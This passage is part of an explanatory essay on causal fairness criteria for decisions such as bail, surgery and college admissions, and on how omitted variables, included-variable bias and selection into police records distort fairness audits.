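m_d(a) = E[P(Y = 1 | D = d, X) | A = a]

Everyone who would offend if detained is now dangerous, and everyone who would not offend if released is safe. The share of dangerous people in group a is therefore m₁(a), the share of safe people is 1 − m₀(a), and the preventable make up the rest, m₀(a) − m₁(a). The detention rates within each stratum are

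Dangerous: P(D = 1, Y = 1 | A = a) / m₁(a)

Preventable: [m₀(a) − P(Y = 1 | A = a)] / [m₀(a) − m₁(a)]

Safe: 1 − P(D = 0, Y = 0 | A = a) / [1 − m₀(a)]

The formula for the dangerous works because a detained person who offends must be dangerous. The formula for the safe works because a released person who doesn't offend must be safe. For the preventable, P(Y = 1 | A = a) includes all the dangerous people and the preventable people whom the judge released, so subtracting it from m₀(a) leaves the preventable people whom the judge detained.

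In another invented example, the judge detained 44 of 100 people from one group, of whom 24 offended, and released the other 56, of whom 16 offended. The adjusted crime rates are 50 per cent under release and 30 per cent under detention, as in the earlier example. The detention rates are then 0.24/0.30 = 80 per cent for the dangerous, (0.50 − 0.40)/0.20 = 50 per cent for the preventable and 1 − 0.40/0.50 = 20 per cent for the safe.

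The raw crime rates were 29 per cent among the people the judge released and 55 per cent among those the judge detained. The covariates therefore have to account for a large difference between the two groups, and the result is only as reliable as that adjustment.

These formulas also require monotonicity, which Imai and Jiang's own table violates because it has a backlash stratum. An auditor who applied them to that table anyway, even with perfect knowledge of m₀ and m₁, would report a false disparity. The auditor would conclude that the judge detains 29 per cent of safe people in group 0 and 25 per cent in group 1, when the true rate is 20 per cent in both.

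In *Causal Fairness for Outcome Control*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2023) prove that without monotonicity, no amount of data, even experimental data, is enough to determine whether a decision satisfies principal fairness, because the two potential outcomes are never observed together. Monotonicity seems plausible for some interventions, such as tutoring, but is doubtful for surgery, which kills some patients who would otherwise have lived, and for detention if losing a job or a home can push someone into crime.

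*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes a narrower measure, the share of people in each group who receive an intervention among those it would help. These are the people with Y(1) > Y(0), when Y = 1 is a good outcome. Comparing this share across groups tests principal fairness for a single stratum, so it also requires monotonicity. Without that assumption, the share can only be narrowed to a range. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) measures the principal fairness of judges' decisions in a randomised experiment.

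### Passing one test and failing the other

Principal fairness and counterfactual fairness don't imply each other, even when both groups have the same mix of strata. Imai and Jiang show this with a characteristic X that is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The probability of belonging to group 1 equals X, but X is not an effect of group membership. Neither X nor the group is related to a person's stratum. They compare two rules for detention.

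| Rule: detain if | Detained if all were in group 0 | Detained if all were in group 1 | Actually detained, group 0 | Actually detained, group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5X − A ≥ 1 | 60% | 20% | 36% | 36% |
| 2.5X ≥ 1 | 60% | 60% | 36% | 84% |

The first rule uses the protected attribute directly. It detains members of group 0 with X of at least 0.4 and members of group 1 with X of at least 0.8. Anyone with X between these values would be detained in group 0 but not in group 1, so the rule violates counterfactual fairness. But high values of X are more common in group 1. The share of group 1 above 0.8 is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, and the share of group 0 above 0.4 is (1 − 0.4)² = 0.36. The two groups therefore have the same detention rate overall and, because strata are unrelated to X and A, within every stratum, so the rule satisfies principal fairness.

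The second rule is counterfactually fair because it ignores the attribute, so changing a person's group would not change the decision. But in every stratum it detains 84 per cent of group 1 and 36 per cent of group 0, so it violates principal fairness.

I would expect few people to be happy with either rule.

Detaining people according to X is pointless here because X does not predict crime. Under the second rule, the burden of this mistake falls mainly on group 1. The first rule spreads the burden evenly between the groups, but only by holding members of group 0 to a stricter standard than members of group 1 with the same X.

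### Surgeons who can't tell whom they will save

Plečko and Bareinboim object that principal fairness judges decision-makers by knowledge they can't have. In their invented example, Y = 1 means that a cancer patient survives for two years. Each patient has a severity score, W, between 0 and 1. Surgery raises the chance of survival by W/3, for men and women alike. Men are more severely ill on average. The hospital can operate on half of its patients, so it operates on everyone with W above ½.

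This rule ignores sex and saves as many lives as possible. But among the patients whom surgery would save, it treats 7/8 of the men and only 1/2 of the women, which violates principal fairness. The women in this group who go untreated have lower severity scores, and the surgeons can't distinguish them from the many patients with similar scores whom surgery wouldn't help. To equalize the rates, the hospital would have to pass over some patients with more to gain from surgery.

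Their alternative, benefit fairness, compares people with the same expected benefit given what the decision-maker knows:

D ⊥ A | Δ(X), where Δ(X) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X]

The expected benefit is the share of patients whom treatment would save minus the share whom it would kill. Decision unconfoundedness and overlap are enough to identify this difference from data, without assuming monotonicity. The hospital's rule satisfies the criterion.

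Plečko and Bareinboim also tested the criterion on 50,827 intensive-care patients in Boston, of whom doctors put 10.6 per cent on a ventilator. They used sex, age and three measures of illness to estimate how much a ventilator would improve each patient's blood oxygen over the next three hours. At every level of estimated benefit, women were less likely than men to get a ventilator. This could be bias, but it could also reflect the many other things doctors at the bedside know about a patient.

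Benefit fairness has its own weakness, because it takes the decision-maker's information as given. Suppose the hospital recorded severity for men but not for women. Every woman would then have the same expected benefit, 11 percentage points. The hospital would make the best use of its capacity by operating on the 89 per cent of men whose expected benefit is higher than that, and on 11 per cent of the women, chosen at random. This satisfies benefit fairness, even though the hospital would have treated 25 per cent of the women if it had recorded their severity. Principal fairness at least takes into account the women who die because nobody measured how ill they were.

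### Past injustice inside the strata

Supporters of these criteria say they avoid the problem of imagining what a defendant's life would have been like had he been of a different race. A judge can either detain or release the same defendant, and an experimenter can assign that decision at random.

Mishler and colleagues add that the answer would often be useless even if we knew it. Hotline staff must investigate when a child is in danger, regardless of how much danger the child would have faced if they were of another race. Coston and colleagues give the example of a girl who is likely to fail an exam because her parents and teachers gave her less support than they would have given a boy. Treating her as if she had always been a boy might mean refusing her a tutor.

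The claim is right about counterfactual equalized odds, which needs only Y(0), but it is less convincing for principal fairness. Imai and Jiang say that their criterion avoids the cross-world assumptions behind path-specific effects and can be evaluated under ordinary unconfoundedness. But a stratum is a pair of outcomes from two worlds, one with detention and one with release. Such a pair is easier to understand than a change of race, but it can't be observed either, so their formulas need monotonicity to connect the two outcomes.

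Critics also object on moral grounds that principal fairness accepts group differences produced by past injustice. Imai and Jiang treat strata as characteristics that people have before the judge decides. These are fixed from the judge's point of view, but Imai and Jiang acknowledge that racial discrimination can affect people's economic circumstances and, through them, their strata. If segregation and poor schools have left more members of one group likely to offend when released, a judge can detain that group more often and still satisfy principal fairness. *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants* (2025) describes the same pattern in university admissions, where historical injustice has concentrated some minorities in poorer regions. Race is then correlated with academic preparation, although it does not determine anyone's preparation.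 A criterion based on who would graduate if admitted takes that difference in preparation as given.

The seriousness of this objection depends on who is being assessed. A judge at a bail hearing didn't create the segregation and can't undo it by releasing people who will hurt others, so it seems reasonable to assess the judge on how similar people fare. A government that runs the schools as well as the courts partly created the strata. Measurement is a problem in both cases, because re-referrals and arrests are recorded only when someone makes a report or an arrest. If neighbours or police are quicker to do so for one race, that race will appear to have more high-risk people than it does.

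One possible response is conditional principal fairness, which requires equal treatment only among people who share both a stratum and certain covariates (W). Imai and Jiang point out that if W included the historical processes, family background and experiences that link race to crime, the strata would no longer depend on race given W. They warn that this does not justify conditioning on W, since covariates closely tied to race can become a means of discriminating by race. *Do Test Scores Help Teachers Give Better Track Advice to Students?* (2025), which applies principal fairness to teachers' advice on secondary schools, concludes that the choice between the conditional and unconditional versions "is not statistical".

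Plečko and Bareinboim respond by correcting the benefit. In their surgery example, women are less severely ill because regular screening catches their cancer earlier. If the clinicians regard the resulting difference in treatment as unfair, they can replace each woman's benefit with the benefit she would have had at the severity of a man of the same rank, and operate on everyone whose corrected benefit exceeds 25 percentage points. Men and women then get surgery at equal rates. But a woman with a severity of 0.4 gets an operation that raises her chance of survival by 13 points, while a man with a severity of 0.7, who would gain 23 points, does not get one. The clinicians must also imagine how ill each woman would have been as a man and assume that she would have kept her rank, so the correction relies on the counterfactuals about sex that these criteria were supposed to avoid.

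## Whether causal criteria conflict, and what enforcing them costs

Chouldechova showed in 2017 that equalized odds and predictive parity can't both hold when base rates differ between groups and prediction is imperfect. Rahmattalabi and Xiang claim that the causal versions of these criteria have no such conflict.

Their versions compare two imagined worlds. In one, the decision-maker perceives everybody as a member of group 0, and in the other as a member of group 1. The model predicts a decision, such as whether a bank will approve a loan, so D takes the place of Y in the original criteria. Causal equalized odds requires

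P(Ŷ(0) = 1 | D(0) = d) = P(Ŷ(1) = 1 | D(1) = d), for d = 0 and d = 1

and causal predictive parity requires

P(D(0) = 1 | Ŷ(0) = 1) = P(D(1) = 1 | Ŷ(1) = 1)

The theorem is that if causal parity holds, so that E[D(1) − D(0)] = 0, some classifier satisfies both. In world a, let p be the share of people who get a positive decision, t the true positive rate, f the false positive rate and v the share of positive predictions that are correct. These four numbers always obey the identity

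f = [(1 − v) / v] · [p / (1 − p)] · t

This is the identity behind the original conflict, applied to worlds instead of groups. Causal parity makes p the same in both worlds. If t and v also match, f must match too, so the identity does not make the criteria conflict.

### What the premise does

Equal base rates remove the original conflict in the same way. Rahmattalabi and Xiang point out that causal parity is still a different condition, because it compares the same people in two worlds rather than two groups of people. The loan officer who considers only collateral meets causal parity, although she approves 64 per cent of group 0 and 52 per cent of group 1. Suppose a model predicts approval for everyone with collateral and refusal for everyone else.

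| | Group 0 | Group 1 | All 200, seen as group 0 | All 200, seen as group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 75% | 46% | 62% | 62% |
| False positive rate | 33% | 13% | 21% | 21% |
| Correct among positive predictions | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The model satisfies both causal criteria but violates ordinary equalized odds by a wide margin. So the theorem is substantive, but it doesn't settle the older dispute. People can still object that the model misses more than half of the approvals in group 1. The dispute was about the groups' different mixes of applicants, and the causal criteria remove that difference by giving both worlds the same mix.

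The premise also fails where a fairness criterion is most needed. The biased officer would approve 58 per cent of the applicants if they were all in group 0 and 48 per cent if they were all in group 1. If a model has a true positive rate of 70 per cent in both worlds, and 80 per cent of its positive predictions are correct in each, the identity gives false positive rates of 24 and 16 per cent, so the criteria conflict again.

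Rahmattalabi and Xiang's example of a classifier that meets all the criteria is one that uses only pre-treatment variables, but causal parity is not enough to make the example work. For example, one of two equal-sized branches might approve 60 per cent of applicants it perceives as group 1 and 40 per cent of those it perceives as group 0, while the other does the reverse. Causal parity then holds overall. But if a model predicts approval for everyone at the first branch, 60 per cent of its positive predictions are correct when applicants are perceived as group 1, and 40 per cent when they are perceived as group 0. The classifier does meet the criteria if decisions satisfy conditional causal parity, which these branches don't. The theorem still holds, though only a trivial classifier is needed to prove it, since a coin toss satisfies both criteria whenever causal parity holds.

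An analyst can make the premise true by changing the data. In a simulated firm that favours men both at interview and in hiring, Rahmattalabi and Xiang replaced the interview scores and hiring decisions with estimates of what they would have been if the firm had perceived everyone as belonging to one group. A model trained on the altered data had no gap on any of their causal measures. Three standard corrections left a causal gap in hiring of roughly 7 to 14 percentage points, compared with 10.5 in the original data. Their model was 78.8 per cent accurate, against 80.8 per cent for the most accurate of the other three, and it had an 11-point gap in ordinary predictive parity. Rahmattalabi and Xiang reasonably reply that accuracy and the ordinary measures use the firm's biased decisions as the standard.

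Imai and Jiang rely on a different premise, that both groups have the same mix of strata. Under this premise, principal fairness implies all the standard group measures. Principal fairness also makes decision rates within each stratum equal across groups, so decisions and outcomes have the same joint distribution in both groups, and any measure computed from them must be equal. If monotonicity also holds, the standard group measures together imply principal fairness.

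This premise also differs from equal base rates, because recorded outcomes depend on the judge's decisions. Suppose 30 per cent of each group are dangerous, 20 per cent preventable and 50 per cent safe. If a judge detains all the preventable people in one group and none in the other, the crime rates will be 30 and 50 per cent, even though the groups are identical. If the judge satisfies principal fairness, equal strata do imply equal base rates. Imai and Jiang expect their premise to fail in many applications, because discrimination can alter people's strata, so in practice their theorem more often explains why the criteria disagree than reconciles them.

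Some causal criteria conflict directly. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) combines action fairness, which concerns the treatment a person gets, with outcome fairness, which concerns the result. In the counterfactual version, at most one policy satisfies both. Suppose a person would earn 1,000 dollars a year more as a woman than as a man with a training programme, but 2,000 dollars less without it. If the chance of a place is the same for either sex, expected earnings are equal only when that chance is two thirds. If the person would earn less as a woman with or without the programme, no policy can give them both the same chance of a place and the same expected earnings as a woman and as a man.

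### A college that wants graduates and diversity

A more serious charge is that causal criteria harm the people they are supposed to help. Nilforoshan and colleagues make it with a model of college admissions. An applicant's race affects their educational opportunities, which affect both their preparation for college and their test score. Preparation also affects the score. The admissions committee sees only race and test score, and has places for a fixed share b of applicants. With A = 1 for a target group that has had fewer opportunities, the value of admitting an applicant with record x is

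u(x) = E[Y(1) | X = x] + λ · 1[A = 1]

The first term is the applicant's chance of graduating if admitted. The second is a bonus of λ for members of the target group. Committee members may have different values of λ, as long as none is negative.

One policy strongly Pareto dominates another if it fits within the available places and every committee member prefers it. The Pareto frontier is the set of policies that cannot be changed to please some members without displeasing others. Members can reasonably argue about which policy on the frontier to choose, but none has a reason to defend a strongly dominated one.

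Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that counterfactual equalized odds, conditional principal fairness and path-specific fairness almost always rule out every policy on the frontier.

1. On the frontier, the college admits people within each group in order of their chance of graduating. If it didn't, it could swap a weaker applicant for a stronger one from the same group, which would produce more graduates without changing diversity.
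2. Such a policy is just a pair of cutoffs, one for each group. Filling exactly the available places fixes one cutoff once the college has chosen the other, which leaves one free choice.
3. Counterfactual equalized odds imposes two equations, one for applicants who would graduate and one for those who wouldn't.
4. The college can use its one free choice to satisfy the first equation. The second then holds only by coincidence, and moving a few applicants who wouldn't graduate from one side of a cutoff to the other would break it.

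If there are finitely many types of applicant, each possible population is a list of shares that add up to one, and these lists fill a region with a volume. "Almost always" means that the exceptions to the theorem take up zero volume in that region, like the exact centre of a dartboard. Nilforoshan and colleagues use a generalisation of this idea for infinitely many types. But zero volume doesn't mean that an exception is implausible. If both groups had identical distributions of scores and graduation, a single cutoff would satisfy counterfactual equalized odds and also maximise graduation. The theorem also doesn't give the size of the loss, which should be very small when the groups are nearly identical. A college that tolerated a gap of a point or two might lose nothing.

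*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023), a longer sequel, extends the result to ordinary equalized odds, which is not a causal criterion but also imposes too many equations. The result therefore doesn't depend on causality. Demographic parity and counterfactual predictive parity impose only one equation each, so a policy on the frontier can sometimes satisfy them. Even so, counterfactual predictive parity fails in the admissions example. It requires rejected applicants from both groups to have the same average chance of graduating. If the target group has lower graduation rates, the college can achieve this only by setting a higher cutoff for that group, and a common cutoff would produce more graduates and admit more of the target group.

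### When everyone must have the same chance

The most striking result concerns counterfactual fairness, which Nilforoshan and colleagues define for decisions as

E[D(a′) | X] = E[D | X]

In the paper's example, the only policies that satisfy the definition admit every applicant with the same probability. The type of applicant with the highest chance of admission might have had any test score if they had been of the other race. The definition requires their average chance over all those scores to equal their actual chance, which is the maximum. An average can equal the maximum only if every value in it does, so everyone in the other group must have that maximum chance. Each remaining applicant would therefore have the maximum chance if they had belonged to that group, so the definition requires their actual chance to be the same.

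The result holds only if the definition conditions on everything the committee sees, every recorded covariate is an effect of race, and any score is possible for any applicant in the imagined world. Under the same conditions, path-specific fairness leads to the same lottery, even if it forbids only the path through opportunities and test scores. If the file also contained the applicant's age, which race doesn't affect, the college could select on age alone. If race shifted everybody's score by the same amount, like the 40 points in the loan model, the college could use two cutoffs that far apart. Nilforoshan and colleagues think such uniform effects are rare, and they are surely right about test scores.

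*Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them* (2023) has an admissions example in which counterfactual fairness also permits only a purely random policy. Admitting a random applicant does more harm than good on average in that example, so the best counterfactually fair policy is to admit nobody.

### The simulated applicants

Nilforoshan and colleagues simulated 100,000 applicants, a third of them in the target group, with places for half of all applicants and λ = ¼. They computed the highest-utility policy permitted by each of the five definitions they tested. All five policies were strongly dominated, meaning that another policy produced more graduates and admitted more of the target group. For counterfactual and path-specific fairness, the best permitted policy was the lottery.

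Their equations are simple enough that we can estimate what is lost by using the lottery. If admitted, an average applicant from the target group would have a 50 per cent chance of graduating, and one from the other group would have a 67.5 per cent chance.

| Policy | Admitted from the target group | Graduates among those admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 16,700 | 30,800 |
| Top half of each group by test score | 16,700 | about 38,500 |

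The second policy produces more than 7,000 additional graduates with the same diversity. The college could beat the lottery on both graduates and diversity by giving the target group a few more places. Corbett-Davies and colleagues repeated the exercise with a million applicants and places for a quarter of them, and found that none of the policies allowed by any of the definitions reached the frontier.

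### What the argument takes for granted

Both sides of the comparison depend on causal quantities that a real college would have to estimate. Maximising utility requires estimating E[Y(1) | X], including for the kinds of applicant the college usually rejects, and so requires assuming decision unconfoundedness. If the target-group applicants it admitted in the past had unusually good references that nobody recorded, the college will overestimate how many others like them would graduate, and a policy that looks efficient may not be. This is still less demanding than counterfactual fairness, since the college doesn't need to know what anyone's score would have been in another racial group.

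The preferences are the committee's, not the applicants', and they don't cover everything a member might care about. A member who valued equal treatment for its own sake, for example, might prefer a policy that the theorem treats as worse for everybody. The theorem also assumes that members agree on how to rank applicants within each group. If some wanted to favour poorer applicants and others didn't, fewer policies would count as dominated. Nilforoshan and colleagues proved the theorem for utilities that depend only on the applicant's record. Corbett-Davies and colleagues expect it to hold when utility also depends on the eventual outcome, but a general proof was still an open problem when they wrote.

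Some of the policies that dominate the fair ones may not be legally available to American colleges. In the theorem, a policy is "feasible" if the college has enough places, whether or not the policy is lawful. The better policies typically use a separate cutoff for each race, and in 2023 the US Supreme Court barred colleges from explicitly considering race in admissions.

Some causal criteria allow policies on the frontier. *Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms using Causal Inference* (2023) compares each group's graduation rate under the college's policy with the rate if the college didn't exist. In its admissions example, a range of policies on the frontier fully satisfies this criterion. Conditional causal parity for perceived race probably allows such policies too. In Nilforoshan and colleagues' simulation, a single cutoff on test scores satisfies it, because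 the committee would treat the same score the same way whatever race it perceived. At the scores where the cutoff would fall, applicants from the target group are somewhat less likely to graduate than others with the same score, so a common cutoff works like a modest bonus for them, and some value of λ makes that policy optimal. The large losses come from also removing the effects of race on the score.

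### Criteria as filters, diagnostics and rights

Silva replies that counterfactual fairness was meant to restrict the information in a prediction, and that making a decision is a separate step. A college could rank applicants by a counterfactually fair prediction and then reserve places for people from a particular background. This answers the complaint about diversity, but it doesn't help in a case like the simulation, where a fair prediction based on race and test score would be the same for everyone, so the college couldn't use it to rank applicants.

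Another defence is that a criterion can help find discrimination even if nobody should enforce it. For example, Rahmattalabi and Xiang estimate that perceived race changes arrest rates by 8.2 points in New Orleans police stops. If correct, that estimate would matter whatever policy the police ought to follow. The defence is weaker for counterfactual equalized odds, because if efficient policies almost always violate it, a violation is poor evidence that the college did anything wrong. As Corbett-Davies and colleagues argue, whether error rates match depends more on how risk is distributed within each group than on whether the decisions are good for its members.

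One can also treat fairness as a right that institutions may not give up for better results. Corbett-Davies and colleagues grant that someone might favour fair procedures on principle, or because procedures that ignore race earn trust and so improve later outcomes. They object that supporters of the formal criteria often haven't made this case, and they show how such a right can harm patients. Among patients with a 1.5 per cent risk of diabetes according to a model based on age and body mass index, the actual rate is about 1 per cent for white patients and 3 per cent for Asian patients. A clinic that ignores race and screens everyone above 1.5 per cent will test too many white patients and miss Asian patients who have diabetes.

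People can have a right to something even if enforcing it has drawbacks, as enforcing most rights does. But some fairness criteria are much more plausible as rights than others. An applicant can reasonably demand that a college not reject her because of the race it perceives. It is harder to see how she could have a right to counterfactual equalized odds, because that criterion depends on the scores of other people in her group, so the college could violate it without changing how it treats her.

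## How failures of unconfoundedness bias fairness audits

An applicant who suspects that a bank refused her a loan because of her race can't show it from her own file, which holds only one decision. That takes a fairness audit, a study of whether a person, institution or algorithm treats groups unfairly, and auditors usually have only past records. If unconfoundedness fails in those records, an audit can make a fair lender look unfair or an unfair one look fair. Even when the assumption holds, an audit can go wrong if the auditor adjusts for the wrong variables.

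### A missing column

The loan officer in the collateral example applies the same standard to everyone, but she approves 64 per cent of group 0 and 52 per cent of group 1 because fewer members of group 1 have collateral. If the bank's records omit collateral, an auditor will report a 12-point penalty against group 1 that the officer did not impose.

To see where the 12 points come from, let V be the missing variable. Suppose that having V = 1 changes the chance of approval by γ in both groups, and that belonging to group 1 changes it by τ whether or not the applicant has V. Subtracting one group's approval rate from the other's gives

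P(D = 1 | A = 1) − P(D = 1 | A = 0) = τ + γ · [P(V = 1 | A = 1) − P(V = 1 | A = 0)]

The auditor wants to estimate τ. The rest of the gap is omitted-variable bias, which equals the missing variable's effect on the decision multiplied by its imbalance between the groups. For collateral, the effect is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 and the imbalance is 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3, so the bias is −0.12, which is the entire gap because τ is zero here.

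The same formula can hide discrimination. Suppose group 1 now has more collateral than group 0, but the officer's approval rate at each level of collateral is 10 percentage points lower for group 1 than for group 0.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Share with collateral | 30% | 55% |
| Approved, with collateral | 80% | 70% |
| Approved, without collateral | 40% | 30% |
| Approved in all | 52% | 52% |

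The bias is 0.4 × 0.25 = +0.10, which exactly cancels the penalty of −0.10. An auditor without the collateral column would find demographic parity and clear an officer who lowers group 1's approval rate by 10 percentage points.

When the auditor has other covariates, the formula applies among people with the same recorded values, and the bias is often smaller. If the bank recorded income, and the gap in collateral within each income band were 5 points instead of 30, the bias would fall from 12 points to 2. But recording more variables can also increase the bias. Suppose group 1 also has better references, which nobody recorded, and these add 10 points to its approval rate. If neither collateral nor references are recorded in the original example, the two biases nearly cancel and the auditor reports a gap of −2. If the bank then records collateral, the estimate moves to +10, further from the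 true value of zero.

*Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) calls omitted-variable bias the rule rather than the exception. Measuring everything that matters to a decision is usually too expensive, and most of what goes unmeasured probably has at least a weak link to race or sex. Some bias is therefore nearly always present, but a weak link often adds little, because the bias is the variable's effect on the approval rate multiplied by the difference in how common the variable is between groups. If a variable changes approval by 10 percentage points and is 10 points more common in one group, the bias is one point. That is serious in an audit meant to detect a two-point gap, but hardly matters when the measured gap is twenty points.

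### Adjusting for the rule that is under suspicion

An auditor who adjusts for every recorded variable to avoid confounding can miss discrimination, as *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971) illustrates. In 1955 the Duke Power Company began to require a high school diploma for promotion, which ruled out most of its black employees. The Supreme Court found that the requirement had little to do with job performance and was therefore unlawful, whatever the company's motive. An auditor who adjusted for diplomas would compare black and white employees who both had one, see that the company promoted them equally often, and find nothing wrong.

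Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues work this out in a small model in *Supporting Information for Measuring Disparate Impact in Human and Machine Decisions*. Half of the employees are black, half have diplomas, and ρ is the correlation between being black and having a diploma. The company promotes only people with diplomas, and their chance of promotion rises with experience, averaging one half among both black and white diploma holders. If ρ is −0.4, then 30 per cent of black employees and 70 per cent of white employees have diplomas, so the company promotes 15 per cent of black employees and 35 per cent of white employees. Adjusting for experience alone gives a gap of −20 percentage points (ρ/2), while adjusting for diplomas as well gives a gap of zero.

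They call this included-variable bias, a term from the legal scholar Ian Ayres. It can hide deliberate discrimination as well as the effects of careless rules. In redlining, for example, American lenders discriminated by refusing mortgages to people from minority neighbourhoods. An audit that compared only applicants from the same neighbourhood would have found no racial gap.

In the diploma example's model, the company ignores race once it knows about the diploma, so attribute unconfoundedness holds and zero is the correct effect of perceived race on promotion. Using that zero to judge the diploma rule is the mistake. Adjusting for a biased interviewer's scores is worse, because it gives the wrong answer even about whether the firm treats women differently.

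Dropping every doubtful covariate isn't a solution either, since it brings back the missing column. In a segregated city, postcodes largely stand for race, but they may also tell a lender something real about the value of a house. Ayres suggested keeping such variables and limiting how much weight the regression may give them. Jung and colleagues reply that a particular limit is hard to defend, and they propose letting the purpose of the decision set the weight:

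1. Use every covariate, including the protected attribute, to estimate how likely each person is to have the outcome that the decision is about, such as repaying a loan.
2. Compare the decisions for people from different groups who have the same estimated risk.
3. Calculate how much a hidden confounder could change the answer.

A postcode then counts only as far as it predicts repayment, and a diploma that does not predict performance does not count. Leaving the protected attribute out of the risk estimate can distort the comparison. Women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal records, so a model that ignores sex overestimates women's risk.

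Jung and colleagues applied this method to 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police between 2008 and 2011, with risk defined as the chance that the person carried a weapon. Police searched black and Hispanic people more often than white people with the same estimated risk. These disparities were substantially larger than those from a conventional regression that adjusted for all the covariates, so that adjustment had apparently hidden part of the disparity.

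The method requires someone to specify what the decision is for, and an officer who was looking for drugs will object to an audit based on weapons. The risk estimates come from people whom officers searched, since nobody knows what the others were carrying. If officers search people because they see a bulge under a jacket but don't record it, the model will overestimate the risk for everyone they don't search. So the method relies on decision unconfoundedness, even though the audit is about the treatment of racial groups.

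The economist Gary Becker proposed the outcome test, an audit that needs no covariates. If black borrowers repay more often than white borrowers, the bank has presumably held them to a higher standard. Jung and colleagues show how this can fail. Suppose white applicants have either a 95 or a 50 per cent chance of repaying, black applicants have either a 99 or a 50 per cent chance, and the bank lends to everyone above 90 per cent. Black borrowers will then repay 99 per cent of the time and white borrowers 95 per cent, even though the bank applied the same standard to both. The test fails because it compares average repayment among everyone approved, while the bank's standard concerns the applicants who only just qualify.

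### Records that begin with a stop

Another problem is that police records include only people whom officers stopped. Suppose officers see 1,000 white and 1,000 black people.

| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 100 | 400 |
| Subjected to force | 30 | 70 |
| Force per stop | 30% | 17.5% |
| Force per person seen | 3% | 7% |

A black person whom officers see is more than twice as likely as a white person to experience force, but an auditor who has only the records of stops will conclude that officers are gentler with black people.

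For example, suppose that 100 white people and 100 black people are in a serious situation, such as a fight, and 300 people of each race are doing something minor, such as jaywalking. Officers stop everybody in a serious situation, but they stop people for minor things only if they are black. They use force on 30 of the white people and 45 of the black people in serious situations, and on 25 of the 300 black people stopped for something minor. Black people fare worse both in being stopped and in the use of force, but the minor stops rarely lead to force, so they lower the rate of force per stop for black people.

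Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, made this argument in general form. Let A = 1 for black people and A = 0 for white people, M = 1 for a stop and D = 1 for force. They treat an encounter as the unit and imagine replacing the civilian with one of another race while the place, time and behaviour stay the same. M(a) = 1 if officers would stop a civilian of race a in that encounter, and 0 otherwise. Encounters with M(0) = M(1) = 1 are "always-stop" encounters, like the fights, and those with M(1) = 1 and M(0) = 0 are "racial stops", like the jaywalking. The records contain only always-stop encounters for white people but a mix of both kinds for black people.

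Their derivation assumes that officers use force only in stops and record it, that they never stop anyone only for being white, and that encounters with black and white people are otherwise comparable. Write ρ now for the share of stopped black people whom officers would have let pass had they been white. The difference in force per stop is then

P(D = 1 | A = 1, M = 1) − P(D = 1 | A = 0, M = 1) = effect − ρ · P(D = 1 | A = 0, M = 1)

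where the effect is E[D(1, M(1)) − D(0, M(0)) | A = 1, M = 1], the additional force that stopped black people faced because of their race, counting the stop itself. In the example, ρ is 300/400 = 0.75, so the last term is 0.75 × 30 = 22.5 points. The difference per stop is −12.5 points, so the effect is +10. We can check this directly. Had the 400 stopped black people been white, officers would have stopped 100 of them and used force on 30, so 40 of the 70 uses of force happened because of race.

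The economist Roland Fryer had written that regression can recover the effect of race if race is as good as random given the covariates. Knox and colleagues show that this condition isn't enough when the data contain only stops. Even if chance alone decided the race of the person in each encounter, the stops of white people would still involve more serious cases, on average, than the stops of black people, so the bias doesn't come from a missing variable.

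They then reanalysed about five million New York stops from 2003 to 2013, which Fryer had also studied. Police used force on black and Hispanic people 779,894 times, where force means laying hands on a person or anything more severe. The usual comparison, adjusted for covariates, implied that about 10 per cent of these incidents would not have happened if the person had been white. With the correction, the figure was 39 per cent.

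The correction is proportional to ρ, which can't be estimated from the stop records. Knox and colleagues took it from earlier research on New York, which implied that 32 per cent of the stops of black people and 35 per cent of those of Hispanic people were racial. Another study supports a similar figure, having found weapons or other evidence of the suspected crime in 3.8 per cent of stops of white people but only 2.5 per cent of comparable stops of black people. Even if racial stops never turned up such evidence, they would have to make up about 34 per cent of the stops of black people to lower the rate that much. If the true share were half what Knox and colleagues assumed, the 39 per cent would fall to about 25 per cent, still far above 10. A *Corrigendum* (2026) reports that a coding error had set ρ to 0.35 instead of 0.32 in one table's estimates for black civilians, and that fixing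 it changes the numbers slightly but not the conclusions.

The more doubtful assumption is that encounters are comparable. Knox and colleagues don't try to defend it. They say they aim to show that a deep problem remains even if someone solves the familiar problem of omitted variables.

Counting the people whom officers saw but didn't stop would remove the need to guess ρ. Knox and colleagues suggest using highway cameras to photograph a random sample of passing cars, then matching the number plates to police records. To compare force per person as a ratio, an auditor needs only the ratio of stopping rates and the ratio of force per stop. Here, multiplying the ratio per stop, 17.5/30, by the ratio of stopping rates, 4, gives a ratio per person of 7/3. Knowing that officers are four times as likely to stop a black person is therefore enough to show that the comparison per stop gets the direction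 of the disparity wrong.

### Studying the second decision alone

Gaebler and colleagues reply that selection needn't ruin an audit if the auditor asks about a later decision. Take M = 1 to be an arrest and D = 1 a prosecutor's decision to charge. The arrest comes before the prosecutor perceives the suspect's race, so it is pre-treatment for the charging decision. Their target is the second-stage effect,

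E[D(1) − D(0) | M = 1]

where only the prosecutor's perception changes. It asks whether prosecutors would have charged the people whom police actually arrested at a different rate had they perceived them as members of the other race.

Given subset ignorability (unconfoundedness among arrested people), overlap and consistency, this effect equals

Σₓ {E[D | A = 1, X = x, M = 1] − E[D | A = 0, X = x, M = 1]} · P(X = x | M = 1)

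This is the adjustment formula restricted to arrested people. The proof has the same steps, none of which depends on how the police chose whom to arrest. Even lies in the police reports don't bias the result if X includes what the prosecutor relied on.

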